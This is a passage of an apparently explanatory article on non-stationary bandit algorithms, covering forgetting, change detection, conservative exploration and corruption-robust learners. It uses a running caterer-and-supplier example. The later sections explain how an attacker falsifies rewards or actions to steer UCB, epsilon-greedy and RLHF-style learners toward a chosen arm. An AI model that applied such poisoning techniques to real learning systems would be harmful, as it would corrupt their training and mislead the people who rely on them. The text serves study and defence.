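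A learner that doesn't know the budget cannot match these rates for every budget at once. Zhang proves that, in some environment, its regret is larger than that of a learner that knows the budget by a factor that grows at least like $(T/K)^{1/4}$. For example, the ideal policy for a budget of zero is explore-then-commit with one trial per arm, which fails badly if an arm can improve.

### Settling for an arm that is good enough

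Much of the loss from staying ready for change comes from the choice of benchmark. Dynamic regret penalises a learner for missing an improvement in another arm, even if the arm it uses performs as well as before. The caterer, however, may only need bread on time on at least 70 per cent of days. In that case supplier A's 80 per cent is enough, and the caterer loses nothing that matters to it when supplier B rises to 95 per cent.

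Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in 1956 for accepting an adequate option instead of looking for the best one. Satisficing regret is the total amount by which the chosen arms' means fall short of a threshold. If at least one arm is above the threshold and nothing changes, a learner can keep this regret below a constant, however long it runs. One simple rule is to choose the arm with the highest average reward so far if that average meets the threshold, and otherwise to choose an arm at random.

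In March 2026, Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, showed that a single breakpoint can end this. (This is a different Zhang.) In their construction, one of two arms is $\Delta$ above the threshold and the other is $\Delta$ below it, and the arms swap places at each breakpoint. For any policy, the worst-case regret with $S\ge 1$ breakpoints is at least of order

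$$\frac{S+1}{\Delta}\,\log\frac{\Delta^2T}{S+1},$$

provided that $T$ is large enough. It therefore grows with $T$ even if the environment changes only once.

When the arm in use falls below the threshold, its own rewards reflect the change, so exploration is not the main obstacle. The learner must instead decide whether a run of bad rewards means that the arm has changed or is just bad luck. A longer horizon makes a misleading run more likely at some point, so the learner needs more evidence before it abandons the arm, roughly $\log T/\Delta^2$ rewards. If the arm has changed, the learner loses $\Delta$ with each of them, for a total loss of order $\log T/\Delta$. Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that does about this well on each stationary stretch.

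The lower bound comes from the number of moments at which the change could have happened. The more candidates there are, the more information the learner needs to single one out. Rewards provide information about when the change occurs only when the learner might be using the bad arm, and in those rounds it risks a loss.

Still, logarithmic growth is slow. Between 10,000 rounds and a million, $\ln T$ rises by half while $\sqrt T$ rises tenfold. Zhang and colleagues also describe a case in which regret stays constant however many breakpoints there are: one arm stays above the threshold throughout, and no arm above it ever falls below. The simple rule for stationary problems then works unchanged. All of these results need at least one arm above the threshold on each stationary stretch, so that the learner has something to switch to. A caterer cannot count on that if both suppliers depend on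 the same flour mill.

### Can the daily cost be capped?

An operator who accepts that exploration costs something may still want to limit how much it can lose along the way. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, model a company that wants to test new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. Earlier work had required this only at one chosen moment in the future. If $\mu_0$ is the known mean reward of a default arm, $x_s$ is the reward in round $s$ and $\alpha$ is the fraction the company is willing to lose, the requirement is

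$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}x_s\ge(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every } t.$$

Some versions apply this to expected rewards instead of the rewards received. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) treats $\alpha$ as how much risk the manager will accept, so a larger value allows more exploration.

Under this requirement, the service must build up a surplus of punctual deliveries before it can risk an order from B. Suppose the caterer knows that A is on time on 80 per cent of days and sets $\alpha$ to 5 per cent, so that it needs an average of at least 0.76 punctual deliveries a day. Each order from A adds 0.04 to the surplus on average. The first order from B might fail completely and reduce the surplus by 0.76, so the service orders from A 19 times first. Once it has good evidence that B is on time on 60 per cent of days, an order from B reduces the surplus by only 0.16 on average, and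 every fifth order can go to B.

Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm for rewards with fixed distributions is close to optimal. In the adversarial setting, staying above the baseline appears to sacrifice more reward, at least for the algorithm they analyse. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) argues that simple changes to the safety check and the choice of arm may significantly improve on the earlier methods.

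A cap of this kind does not remove the trade-off between stationary regret and regret after a change. In Zhang's example with two arms, the favourite gives a reward of 0.5 and a probe loses 0.25. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 per cent, the learner's allowance for losses grows by 0.0025 a round, enough for one probe every 100 rounds, which corresponds to the 1 per cent row of the table. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 per cent, the allowance covers only one probe every 1,000 rounds, and regret after an improvement can be about 250 instead of 50.

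The operator also cannot ask for zero loss. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers problems in which an action also affects what happens later, and states that it is impossible to guarantee never collecting less reward than the baseline would have. Building up savings is also harder in these problems, because following the baseline policy may not add to them immediately.

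A more serious problem arises if the baseline gets worse. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) assumes, like earlier work, that the default arm's reward is known and constant. Suppose the caterer has ordered only from A for 500 mornings, saving 20 deliveries, and A's on-time rate then drops from 80 to 40 per cent. If the software keeps crediting every order from A with 0.8, it will show growing savings even though half the deliveries it counts as on time are late.

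Counting the actual deliveries does not solve the problem. Each order from A now falls 0.36 short of the required 0.76, so the savings run out after about 56 mornings. After that, the safety check blocks all exploration and sends every order to A, even though A is causing the shortfall. B would be better, at 60 per cent, but it could not meet the requirement either.

The alternative is to let the requirement move with the baseline. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* gives the baseline a separate expected reward in each round and, in its basic version, assumes that the learner knows it. If the caterer knew that A had fallen to 40 per cent, the required average for new orders would fall to 0.38, and orders from B would add to its savings instead of using them up. But staying with A would also count as safe, even though A would be only two thirds as punctual as B. The model also assumes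 a fixed relationship between the baseline's reward and observable features of each round. If A gets worse for a reason that those features do not capture, the caterer has to detect the fall from A's recent deliveries, without letting 500 mornings of good service outweigh them.

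## How can a learner forget old evidence or detect a change?

A learner can keep old evidence from outweighing new evidence in two ways. It can forget at a steady rate, or it can test for a change and discard its records when the test raises an alarm. A learner that forgets steadily doesn't need to detect changes, but it must keep relearning what it had already learned. Testing avoids most of this relearning when nothing is changing. Requiring stronger evidence before an alarm reduces false alarms but delays the response to real changes.

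### Discounts and sliding windows

Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, applies the UCB formula to averages and counts in which the discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of older rewards:

$$N_t(\gamma,i)=\sum_{s\le t:\,a_s=i}\gamma^{t-s},\qquad \bar{x}_t(\gamma,i)=\frac{1}{N_t(\gamma,i)}\sum_{s\le t:\,a_s=i}\gamma^{t-s}x_s.$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, a reward from 100 rounds ago has 0.37 times the weight of a current one, and the weights of all past rounds add up to at most 100. Garivier and Moulines introduced sliding-window UCB, which uses only the last $\tau$ rounds.

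After 500 mornings, the caterer's supplier A fell from 80 to 40 per cent. A service that averaged over its whole history needed about 475 more orders before A's average fell to B's. With a window of 100 mornings, it needed about 50, and with a discount of 0.99, about 70.

Under UCB, forgetting also causes exploration. When the learner stops trying an arm, that arm's past rewards lose weight and its bonus grows. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bonus is about 65 per cent larger after 100 rounds without a trial. Under a sliding window, the arm eventually has no rewards on record, so the learner has to try it again. Epsilon-greedy, by contrast, explores at the rate $\epsilon$ however much it has forgotten.

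### How long should the window be?

A short window makes the learner compare the arms repeatedly. Suppose A stays at 80 per cent and B at 60, and the caterer uses sliding-window UCB with the standard bonus. If we ignore noise, the two indices are equal when B receives about 29 of every 100 orders with a window of 100, and about 13 with a window of 1,000. Over 10,000 mornings without any change, the caterer loses about 590 punctual deliveries with the 100-order window and about 260 with the 1,000-order window.

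If A then drops to 40 per cent, its average stays above B's for roughly half the length of the window. During that time, the learner loses up to about 10 deliveries with the short window and up to about 100 with the long one. The long window is therefore better if there is one such change in 10,000 mornings, and the short one is better if there are nine.

Garivier and Moulines prove a general version of this. With $S$ breakpoints, the expected number of rounds in which sliding-window UCB uses a given arm when it is not the best is at most

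$$C\,\frac{T\log\tau}{\tau}+\tau S+\log^2\tau,$$

where $C$ depends on the gap between the arms. The term $T\log\tau/\tau$ is the cost of relearning: there are $T/\tau$ windows, and in each of them the learner needs on the order of $\log\tau$ trials to rule out the weak arm again. The term $\tau S$ is the cost of stale data, because up to $\tau$ rounds pass after each breakpoint before the window holds only new rewards.

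For rewards between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines recommend a window of $2\sqrt{T\log T/S}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $S$ is the number of breakpoints. Over 10,000 rounds, this is about 610 rounds with one breakpoint and 200 with nine. The resulting regret is of order $\sqrt{ST\log T}$, slightly better than the $\sqrt{ST}\log T$ achieved by discounting. For a fixed number of breakpoints, both rates are within logarithmic factors of the lower bound for any policy, which is of order $\sqrt T$. Setting the window or the discount this way requires knowing $T$ and $S$ in advance.

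If changes occur at a constant rate, the best window no longer grows with $T$. With one breakpoint every 1,000 rounds, the best window is about 170 rounds long, and the regret bound grows in proportion to $T$.

The proofs cover only abrupt changes, but Garivier and Moulines also simulated two arms, with the average reward of one rising and falling smoothly around that of the other. Discounted and sliding-window UCB both followed the cycles, while plain UCB1 failed to identify the better arm.

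### Scheduled restarts and gradual drift

Besbes and colleagues deal with drift by discarding all past evidence at regular intervals. Their algorithm, Rexp3, divides the rounds into batches of equal length and restarts EXP3 at the start of each batch. EXP3 picks arms at random, giving exponentially more weight to those that have done well.

A rough calculation shows how long a batch should be. In a batch of $b$ rounds, a good algorithm loses about $\sqrt{Kb}$ while it learns which of the $K$ arms is best, so $T/b$ batches cost about $T\sqrt{K/b}$. If the mean rewards move by a total of $V$, drift within the batches costs about $Vb$. The two costs are equal when $b=K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$, and each is then

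$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

For two arms, a variation budget of 1 and 10,000 rounds, this gives a batch of about 585 rounds, or 17 batches in all.

Besbes and colleagues prove that no policy can achieve a better rate if rewards can change in any way that stays within the budget. Their proof also divides the rounds into batches. In each batch, one randomly chosen arm is slightly better than the others. Its advantage is too small for the learner to identify it reliably before the batch ends, and nothing learned in one batch helps in the next. Ignoring constants, a budget of 1 allows about 21 changes with an advantage of 0.046 each over 10,000 rounds, and 100 changes of 0.01 over a million rounds. The rate for drift is worse than the rate for breakpoints because a fixed budget allows more and smaller changes as $T$ grows, while a fixed $S$ does not.

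Either measure can give the smaller figure. For the supplier that slips by 0.4 percentage points a day for 100 days, $S$ is 100 and $V$ is 0.4. Over 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{ST}$ is 1,000 but $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is about 340.

### A limit that no window avoids

Sliding-window UCB cannot reach the $\sqrt T$ rate in the worst case, even if the environment changes only once. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that for every window between $K$ and $T$ rounds long, some environment with at most one breakpoint causes a regret of at least

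$$\frac{1}{20}\min\left\{T,\;(K\ln T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\right\}.$$

Mendelson and Tadmor use one environment for short windows and another for long ones. For short windows, the environment never changes. One arm always gives a small reward $\Delta$ and the others give none. If the learner has spent nearly the whole window on the best arm, that arm's bonus is small and some other arm's is large. They choose $\Delta$ so small that it cannot make up the difference until the other arms fill at least 15 per cent of the window. Each round wasted on another arm belongs to at most $\tau$ later windows, so the learner has to keep wasting more. The total loss is of order $T\sqrt{K\ln\tau/\tau}$.

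The trick that locks ordinary UCB onto a mediocre arm after a change still works against a long window, but the lock lasts only until the old observations start to leave the window, so the loss is proportional to $\tau$. A longer window reduces the loss from the small gap but increases the loss from the lock. The best compromise still leaves a regret of order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring the factor in $K$ and the logarithm.

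This appears to contradict Garivier and Moulines, whose regret bound grows like $\sqrt{T\log T}$ when the number of breakpoints is fixed, but the two results treat the gap between the arms differently. Garivier and Moulines keep the gap fixed as $T$ grows, and their bound contains a constant that becomes very large when the gap is small. Mendelson and Tadmor let the environment choose a new gap for each $T$ and $\tau$. With two arms and the window that Garivier and Moulines recommend, the difficult gap is about 0.22 for 10,000 rounds and 0.07 for a million. The gap is constant within each run but smaller in longer runs. If the caterer's suppliers always differ by 0.2, the more favourable $\sqrt{T\log T}$ rate applies.

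The $T^{2/3}$ limit is specific to standard sliding-window UCB. EXP3.S, a version of EXP3 that keeps exploring all arms, achieves regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(KT)}$ on every environment with at most one breakpoint. The difference may not matter in practice, because with two arms and one breakpoint, Mendelson and Tadmor's lower bound for sliding-window UCB exceeds the guarantee that Garivier and Moulines quote for EXP3.S only after more than a trillion rounds. In Garivier and Moulines' simulation of 10,000 rounds, sliding-window UCB found the best arm again much faster than EXP3.S did.

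### How CUSUM detects a change

The best-known change detector is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Its basic form requires knowing the distributions before and after the change. Suppose an arm succeeds 50 per cent of the time and may improve to 60. CUSUM keeps a score that starts at zero. Each success adds $\ln(0.6/0.5)$, or 0.182, because successes are more likely under the new rate, and each failure subtracts $\ln(0.5/0.4)$, or 0.223. CUSUM resets the score to zero whenever it would fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $h$.

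Before the change, the score loses 0.020 per observation on average and stays near zero. After the change, it gains 0.020 on average. This average gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions. For an arm whose success rate moves from $p$ to $q$, it is

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

CUSUM avoids belief inertia by resetting its score to zero whenever the score would fall below zero, so a long period at the old rate does not delay the alarm.

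The threshold determines how often the detector raises false alarms. While nothing has changed, the chance that the score climbs from zero to $h$ before returning is at most $e^{-h}$, so false alarms are on average at least $e^h$ observations apart. For one false alarm per 10,000 observations, $h=\ln 10{,}000=9.21$ is enough. After a change, the score climbs to this threshold in about

$$\frac{\ln(\text{mean time between false alarms})}{D(q\,\|\,p)}=\frac{9.21}{0.0201}\approx 457$$

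observations. Fewer false alarms cost surprisingly little. One per million observations instead of one per 10,000 raises the delay only to about 690, because the delay depends on the logarithm. The size of the change matters far more: a rise from 50 to 90 per cent takes only about 25 observations to detect.

But the detector counts observations, and a bandit learner observes only the arm it chooses. If it probes the improving arm in 1 per cent of rounds, 457 observations take about 45,700 rounds. A better formula would not help much, since Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM minimises the worst average delay for a given rate of false alarms. The learner has to probe more often, which means giving up some reward even when nothing has changed.

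Change detection almost eliminates the caterer's delay in responding to a change in the supplier it is using, but shortens the delay by only about a fifth for the supplier it rarely uses. When A falls from 80 to 40 per cent, CUSUM detects the change after about 24 orders from A, compared with about 475 for the lifetime average. When B improves from 60 to 95 per cent, CUSUM needs about 28 orders from B. An epsilon-greedy service that orders from B on one morning in twenty takes about 550 mornings to collect them, compared with about 700 when it averaged over its whole history.

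### Adding a detector to a bandit algorithm

A bandit learner does not know the success rates before and after a change, so it cannot use CUSUM in its basic form. Liu, Lee and Shroff (2018), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, replace the old rate with the average of an arm's first $M$ rewards, $\hat u_0$. They then keep two scores, one for improvements and one for declines. The score for declines adds

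$$\hat u_0-x-\varepsilon$$

after each reward $x$ and resets to zero if it becomes negative. The score for improvements adds $x-\hat u_0-\varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ pulls both scores down while nothing has changed. (It has nothing to do with the exploration rate of epsilon-greedy.)

Suppose the caterer has correctly estimated A's punctuality at 80 per cent and sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. Each late delivery adds 0.7 to the score for declines, and each punctual one subtracts 0.3. If A's punctuality falls to 40 per cent, the score rises by 0.3 per order on average. A threshold of 9.5 keeps false alarms at least 10,000 orders apart on average, and the average delay is then at most 35 orders by Liu and colleagues' bound. Not knowing the new rate therefore adds about ten orders to the delay.

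Their algorithm, CUSUM-UCB, runs a separate detector for every arm. When a detector raises an alarm, the algorithm discards that arm's record and the UCB bonus becomes large again. With probability $\alpha$ in each round, the algorithm ignores the UCB indices and picks an arm at random, so that the detectors of neglected arms also receive data. If $F$ is the expected number of false alarms and $D$ the expected detection delay in rounds, the expected number of rounds in which it uses arm $i$ when a better one exists is at most

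$$(S+F)\left(\frac{4\ln T}{\Delta_i^2}+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)+S\,D+\frac{\alpha T}{K}+\frac{\pi^2}{3},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the smallest gap between arm $i$ and the best arm while arm $i$ is not the best. Every alarm, true or false, makes the learner compare the arms again. Every real change costs it the detection delay, and the random choices cost it a little all the time. A higher threshold reduces $F$ but increases $D$, and a larger $\alpha$ shortens $D$ but increases the cost of random choices. With the best settings, regret is of order $\sqrt{ST\log(T/S)}$ for fixed gaps.

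That is only slightly better than a sliding window, because both methods incur regret in finding changes on arms they rarely use. Liu and colleagues point to an earlier detector by Yu and Mannor that achieves a regret of order $S\log T$ when the learner can also observe arms it did not choose. A caterer who could see a neighbour's delivery records from B would have such observations.

In experiments, the advantage of detection was larger than expected from the theory. Liu and colleagues used click records from Yahoo's front page to choose among five news articles. They fitted a curve of the form $at^b+c$ to each algorithm's regret, where $b=1$ means that regret grows linearly with time. The exponent $b$ was 1 for discounted UCB, sliding-window UCB and Rexp3, and 0.69 for CUSUM-UCB. With 100 articles, the exponent for CUSUM-UCB rose to 0.85, which is expected because random exploration has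 to cover more articles.

The Yahoo experiment also included the Page-Hinkley test, which compares each reward with a running average of all rewards instead of a fixed early average. It did better than CUSUM in a synthetic environment but worse on the five Yahoo articles, with an exponent of 0.79. Liu and colleagues think it did worse on Yahoo because the click rates changed often, and the running average drifted towards the new rate before the test could raise an alarm. A patient attacker could also exploit a reference that moves with the data.

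These results come from one real dataset, and Liu and colleagues used prior knowledge of the data to set $\varepsilon$ and $M$. Their proofs assume that every change in an arm's mean is at least $3\varepsilon$ and that breakpoints are far enough apart for the learner to re-estimate each arm. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the guarantee does not cover a supplier that falls from 80 to 60 per cent, because that change of 0.2 is below the minimum of 0.3.

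### Learning without knowing how much will change

All the methods described so far need a setting that depends on how often or how much the environment changes. A learner whose window is set for one breakpoint can perform poorly if there are fifty, and an operator rarely knows the number in advance. AdSwitch, which Auer, Gajane and Ortner extended to any number of arms in 2019, does not need this number.

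*A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) describes AdSwitch, an algorithm that keeps a set of "good" arms that may still be the best and uses them in turn. When the rewards show with high probability that an arm is not the best, AdSwitch moves it to a "bad" set but still tries it occasionally. If it detects a change, it discards all its estimates and puts every arm back in the good set.

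The difficulty is that the right length for a probe depends on the size of the change. A few trials reveal a large improvement, while a small one may take hundreds. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' own version, ArmSwitch, therefore runs probes of many lengths and starts the longer ones less often. In each round, it schedules a probe of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials with probability

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{s}{KT}}$$

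for each $\varepsilon$ in the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, where $s$ is the number of times it has started afresh, including the first. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, it begins by scheduling a probe of 16 trials about once every 570 rounds and one of 256 trials about once every 2,300. It cuts a probe short if the arm is still clearly worse. After three restarts $s$ is 4, and the probes come twice as often. The number of changes it has already found thus takes the place of the unknown $S$.

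ArmSwitch also ignores changes that do not affect which arm is best. If supplier B moves between 50 and 65 per cent every week while A stays at 80, there are many breakpoints, but A is always the best choice. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT(S^*+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $S^*$ counts only the times a different arm becomes best.

Suk and Kpotufe independently obtained similar results in 2022 and proposed a count of changes that also ignores some changes in which arm is best. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* restates their idea. An arm incurs significant regret if, over some stretch of $n$ rounds, its total shortfall against the best arm reaches $\sqrt{Kn}$. A significant shift occurs only when every arm has incurred significant regret since the last significant shift.

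Suppose the better of the caterer's two suppliers changes every 100 mornings, but is never more than 5 percentage points ahead. Staying with the same supplier loses 2.5 deliveries per 100 mornings on average, and this loss takes about 3,100 mornings to become significant. By then the best arm has changed around 30 times, but there has been only one significant shift. Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, has regret of order $\sqrt{KT(L+1)}$ with $L$ significant shifts, again up to logarithmic factors, and does not require $L$ as an input.

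A learner can also adapt to drift and breakpoints at once. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *A New Algorithm for Non-stationary Contextual Bandits*, achieve the smaller of the rates $\sqrt{ST}$ and $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ without knowing $S$ or $V$ in advance. Here $V$ measures changes in the whole distribution of the data. Their algorithm handles contextual bandits, where the learner sees some information, such as the weather, before each choice. From time to time it enters a "replay phase", in which it briefly returns to an earlier way of choosing and checks whether the results still agree with its records. MASTER (Wei and Luo, 2021) runs copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm on several time scales and restarts when it detects a change. It treats the ordinary algorithm as a black box, so it can be combined with many different ones.

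### Do these guarantees apply at realistic horizons?

By 2025, critics had objected that methods of this kind are impractical over any realistic number of rounds. The constants in Chen and colleagues' algorithm show how serious this problem can be. The algorithm restarts at the end of each replay phase if a policy's estimated average regret has changed by more than a threshold that includes a factor of 6,400.

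This threshold never falls below 1,400 in a run of a million rounds with two arms, two policies that each always choose one arm, and a 5 per cent chance of error. True average regret cannot exceed 1. Estimates of it can be larger because the algorithm divides each reward by the probability of the choice that produced it, but they cannot exceed about 260 in a run of this length. The test therefore never triggers a restart, however the rewards change. A single replay phase would have to last more than ten trillion rounds for the threshold to fall below 1.

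META's guarantee has a similar weakness. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* states it with an extra factor of $\log K\,\log^2T$. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{KT}$ is 141, but this factor raises the bound to about 8,300 before the constant in front is included. The largest possible loss is 10,000.

Chen and colleagues chose their constants to make a proof work. A practitioner would use much smaller ones, and the algorithm might then perform well, but the theorem would no longer apply. Even with large constants, the results establish that a learner can, in principle, achieve nearly the best rate without knowing how much will change, which was an open question for bandits until 2018.

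Detection-augmented methods from 2025 and 2026 return to the simpler design of CUSUM-UCB, which pairs an ordinary bandit algorithm with a separate change detector. This design is attractive because operators can set the detector's threshold from the false-alarm rate they can tolerate. If they accept one false alarm per 10,000 observations, for example, they can calculate the threshold and the detection delay for a change of any given size. They still have to decide which changes are large enough to matter and how often to probe neglected arms.

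### When dynamic regret is the wrong target

Liu, Kuang and Van Roy's objection to dynamic regret affects how much a learner should forget. If supplier B tosses a coin every morning to decide whether its van runs, the service should order every day from A, which is 80 per cent reliable. A long memory helps the service learn this.

If we count each change in the result of the toss as a breakpoint, however, there is one every two mornings on average. Garivier and Moulines' formula for constantly changing environments, which they intend for much rarer changes, then recommends a window of about two mornings. With a window that short, sliding-window UCB has to order from B at least once every three mornings, because otherwise it has no record of B. An operator who tunes the window this way loses at least 0.1 deliveries a day compared with always using A, and gains nothing in return, because no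 learner could use these changes.

Counting only significant shifts does not solve this. A's shortfall against the benchmark averages 0.1 a day, which becomes significant after about 200 mornings, and B's becomes significant much sooner. The count therefore keeps rising for as long as the service runs, even though no one could do better than always ordering from A.

The guarantees still hold in this example, but they are too loose to be useful. With a breakpoint every two rounds, $\sqrt{ST}$ is about $0.7\,T$, more than the service could lose by ordering from B every day. An operator can avoid the mistake by comparing the rewards collected by a forgetting learner with those collected by one that keeps its whole history. If the learner with the full history collects more, either the environment is not changing in a way the forgetting learner can follow, or the forgetting learner is discarding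 evidence too fast.

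## How can someone who tampers with feedback mislead a learner?

An attacker who can falsify the rewards a learner observes can make it prefer a bad arm by making the good arms look bad. This often takes very few false rewards, because an efficient learner seldom tries arms that look bad, and the attacker only has to falsify the rewards from those trials.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) places the attacker between the environment and the learner. In each round, the attacker sees which arm the learner chose and the reward it gave, and can alter the reward before the learner observes it. The attacker aims to make the learner choose a particular target arm in almost every round while keeping the total size of the alterations small.

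Suppose supplier A delivers on time on 80 per cent of days and supplier B on 60 per cent. B wants A's orders and gains access to the caterer's delivery log, where it could record its own late deliveries as on time. To match A's record, B would have to falsify one in five of its deliveries for as long as it kept the orders, or about 2,000 over 10,000 mornings.

B needs far fewer false entries if it records A's punctual deliveries as late. If the caterer uses UCB1 and all of A's deliveries appear late, A's average is zero and it gets orders only because of its bonus. If we ignore noise, the caterer then orders from A about 45 times in 10,000 mornings. About 36 of those deliveries are punctual, so B needs that many false entries. The caterer's regret is nearly 2,000 deliveries, compared with about 60 without tampering. Over a million mornings, the number of false entries rises only to about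 60.

The same reasoning applies to any learner whose stationary regret grows like $\log T$. Once the attacker lowers the rewards of all other arms below the target's, the target appears to be the best arm, and the learner tries each of the others only about $\log T$ times. If arm $i$'s true mean is $\delta_i$ above the target's, the attacker changes the rewards by a total of order $\log T\sum_i\delta_i$.

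This version of the attack requires knowing the arms' true means. Jun and colleagues' main result is that an attacker can do nearly as well without them, by estimating the means from the rewards it intercepts and keeping every other arm's recorded average a safe margin below the target's. They prove that the total change the attacker makes to the rewards grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, both against UCB and against epsilon-greedy with an exploration rate that shrinks like $1/t$. In a simulation with ten million rounds, UCB chose the worse of two arms 156 times without the attack and in all but two rounds with it.

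The figure can be as low as two because rewards in this simulation could take any value, so a single enormous false loss kept the learner from using the better arm for a very long time. The worst possible entry in the caterer's log is "late", so the attack takes dozens of entries.

The attacker has to keep falsifying entries for longer against epsilon-greedy with a constant $\epsilon$ of 0.1. This learner orders from A on one morning in twenty however bad A looks, and B has to falsify at least a fifth of those deliveries to keep A's average below its own. That is 100 false entries over 10,000 mornings and 10,000 over a million. Explore-then-commit is the easiest to fool. After a trial of 50 orders each, A typically has 40 punctual deliveries and B has 30, so 11 false entries are enough to make the learner commit to B permanently.

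### Attacks since 2018

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduced the total change to rewards needed to attack UCB to order $\sqrt{\log T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, and gave the first lower bound on that total. Jun and colleagues had reached the same order only for an attacker who knows $T$ in advance.

An attacker can also change the learner's choice on its way to the environment, instead of changing the rewards. Liu and Lai (2020) studied this in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*. An order meant for A might go to a third, much worse supplier, and the caterer would then blame A for the late delivery. This attack on UCB also has a logarithmic cost. Attackers can also falsify the information a learner receives before it chooses, an option that *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists alongside changing rewards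 and choices. *Learning to Attack* (2026) did this to learners that combine neural networks with bandit rules, and used a bandit algorithm to tune the attack. It reports success rates of 78.8 and 76.6 per cent against two UCB-style learners.

The attacker doesn't always need to know which algorithm the learner uses. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) credits Liu and Shroff with a 2019 attack that adapts to an unknown learner.

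### Learners that tolerate some false rewards

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, asked how well a learner can do if an attacker has a limited corruption budget $C$. If $r_t(i)$ is the true reward of arm $i$ in round $t$ and $\tilde r_t(i)$ is the reward after tampering, the budget requires

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i\,|\tilde r_t(i)-r_t(i)|\le C.$$

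The true reward distributions stay fixed, so the same arm is best in every round. The attacker knows how likely the learner is to choose each arm but must prepare its false rewards before the learner chooses. In the caterer's case, $C$ is the number of mornings for which the attacker has prepared a false entry, whether or not the caterer places the order it would affect.

If the learner knows $C$, it can wait for more evidence. False entries can move an average over $n$ rewards by at most $C/n$, so Lykouris and colleagues add $C/n$ to the usual margin of error. With $C=20$ and no noise, the caterer would need 200 orders from each supplier before it could safely rule out B. It would lose 40 punctual deliveries this way even if nobody tampered with the log.

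Their second idea avoids most of this waste. The learner runs a fast copy of the algorithm with ordinary margins and a slow copy that it consults at random in one round out of $C$. Since the attacker cannot predict which rounds those will be, the slow copy receives about one unit of corruption on average. The slow copy takes much longer to eliminate an arm, but when it does, the fast copy must drop that arm too. When $C$ is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues run about $\log T$ copies, each consulted half as often as the one before. Regret can then be about $KC$ times what it would be without corruption, up to logarithmic factors.

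Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, turned this multiplication into an addition. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their algorithm's regret is at most of order

$$KC+\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}\,\log\!\left(\frac{K}{\delta}\log T\right),$$

and it doesn't need to know $C$. It works in epochs of increasing length and never drops an arm permanently. In each epoch it tries an arm about $1/\hat\Delta^2$ times, up to a constant, where $\hat\Delta$ is the arm's estimated gap in the previous epoch. It ignores all earlier data, which limits how long a false reward can do harm.

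This algorithm can actually incur the factor $K$, because an attacker who uses the whole budget in one epoch can make every arm look equally good, and the algorithm then tries all of them many times in the next epoch. The constants are also large. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.05$, the first epoch would last about 17,000 rounds, so the algorithm would choose at random for the entire run.

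Training is a more practical defence, but it lacks the guarantee. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) took a network that learns from the rewards in its input and trained it to withstand attackers who adapt to it. In one set of bandit tests under adaptive attack, its cumulative regret was 21.5, compared with 60.2 for a network without this training. With no attack, its regret was 16.7, compared with 12.1 for the other network, though the first figure has a margin of error of 5.1. A version trained only against non-adaptive attackers had a regret of 11.8 with no attack and 44.6 under an adaptive one.

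### Why some loss is unavoidable

Lykouris and colleagues show with an example that no algorithm can avoid a loss of order $C$. Suppose one supplier is always on time and the other is always late, and the attacker has every delivery recorded as late for the first 20 mornings. The log gives the caterer no way to tell the suppliers apart during that time, so the caterer can only guess and loses ten punctual deliveries on average, or $C/2$.

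Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, seem to do better. Their algorithm chooses arms at random, with probabilities that depend on estimated past losses. If $\Delta$ is the smallest gap, its regret against the best fixed arm is at most of order

$$\frac{K\log T}{\Delta}+\sqrt{\frac{CK\log T}{\Delta}},$$

which grows only with the square root of $C$. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, proves a lower bound that matches this up to a logarithmic factor.

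The two results are compatible because they are based on different rewards. The $\sqrt C$ bound uses the rewards *after* tampering. By that measure the caterer loses nothing in the first 20 mornings, since both suppliers have only late deliveries on record. Ito shows that switching to the true rewards can change the regret by up to $2C$, so the loss can again be of order $C$. The right measure depends on the attack. If B bribes A's drivers to arrive late, the late deliveries are real and the caterer should count them. If B only edits the log, the caterer should use the true rewards, because the guests had their bread on time.

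### When does random exploration protect the learner?

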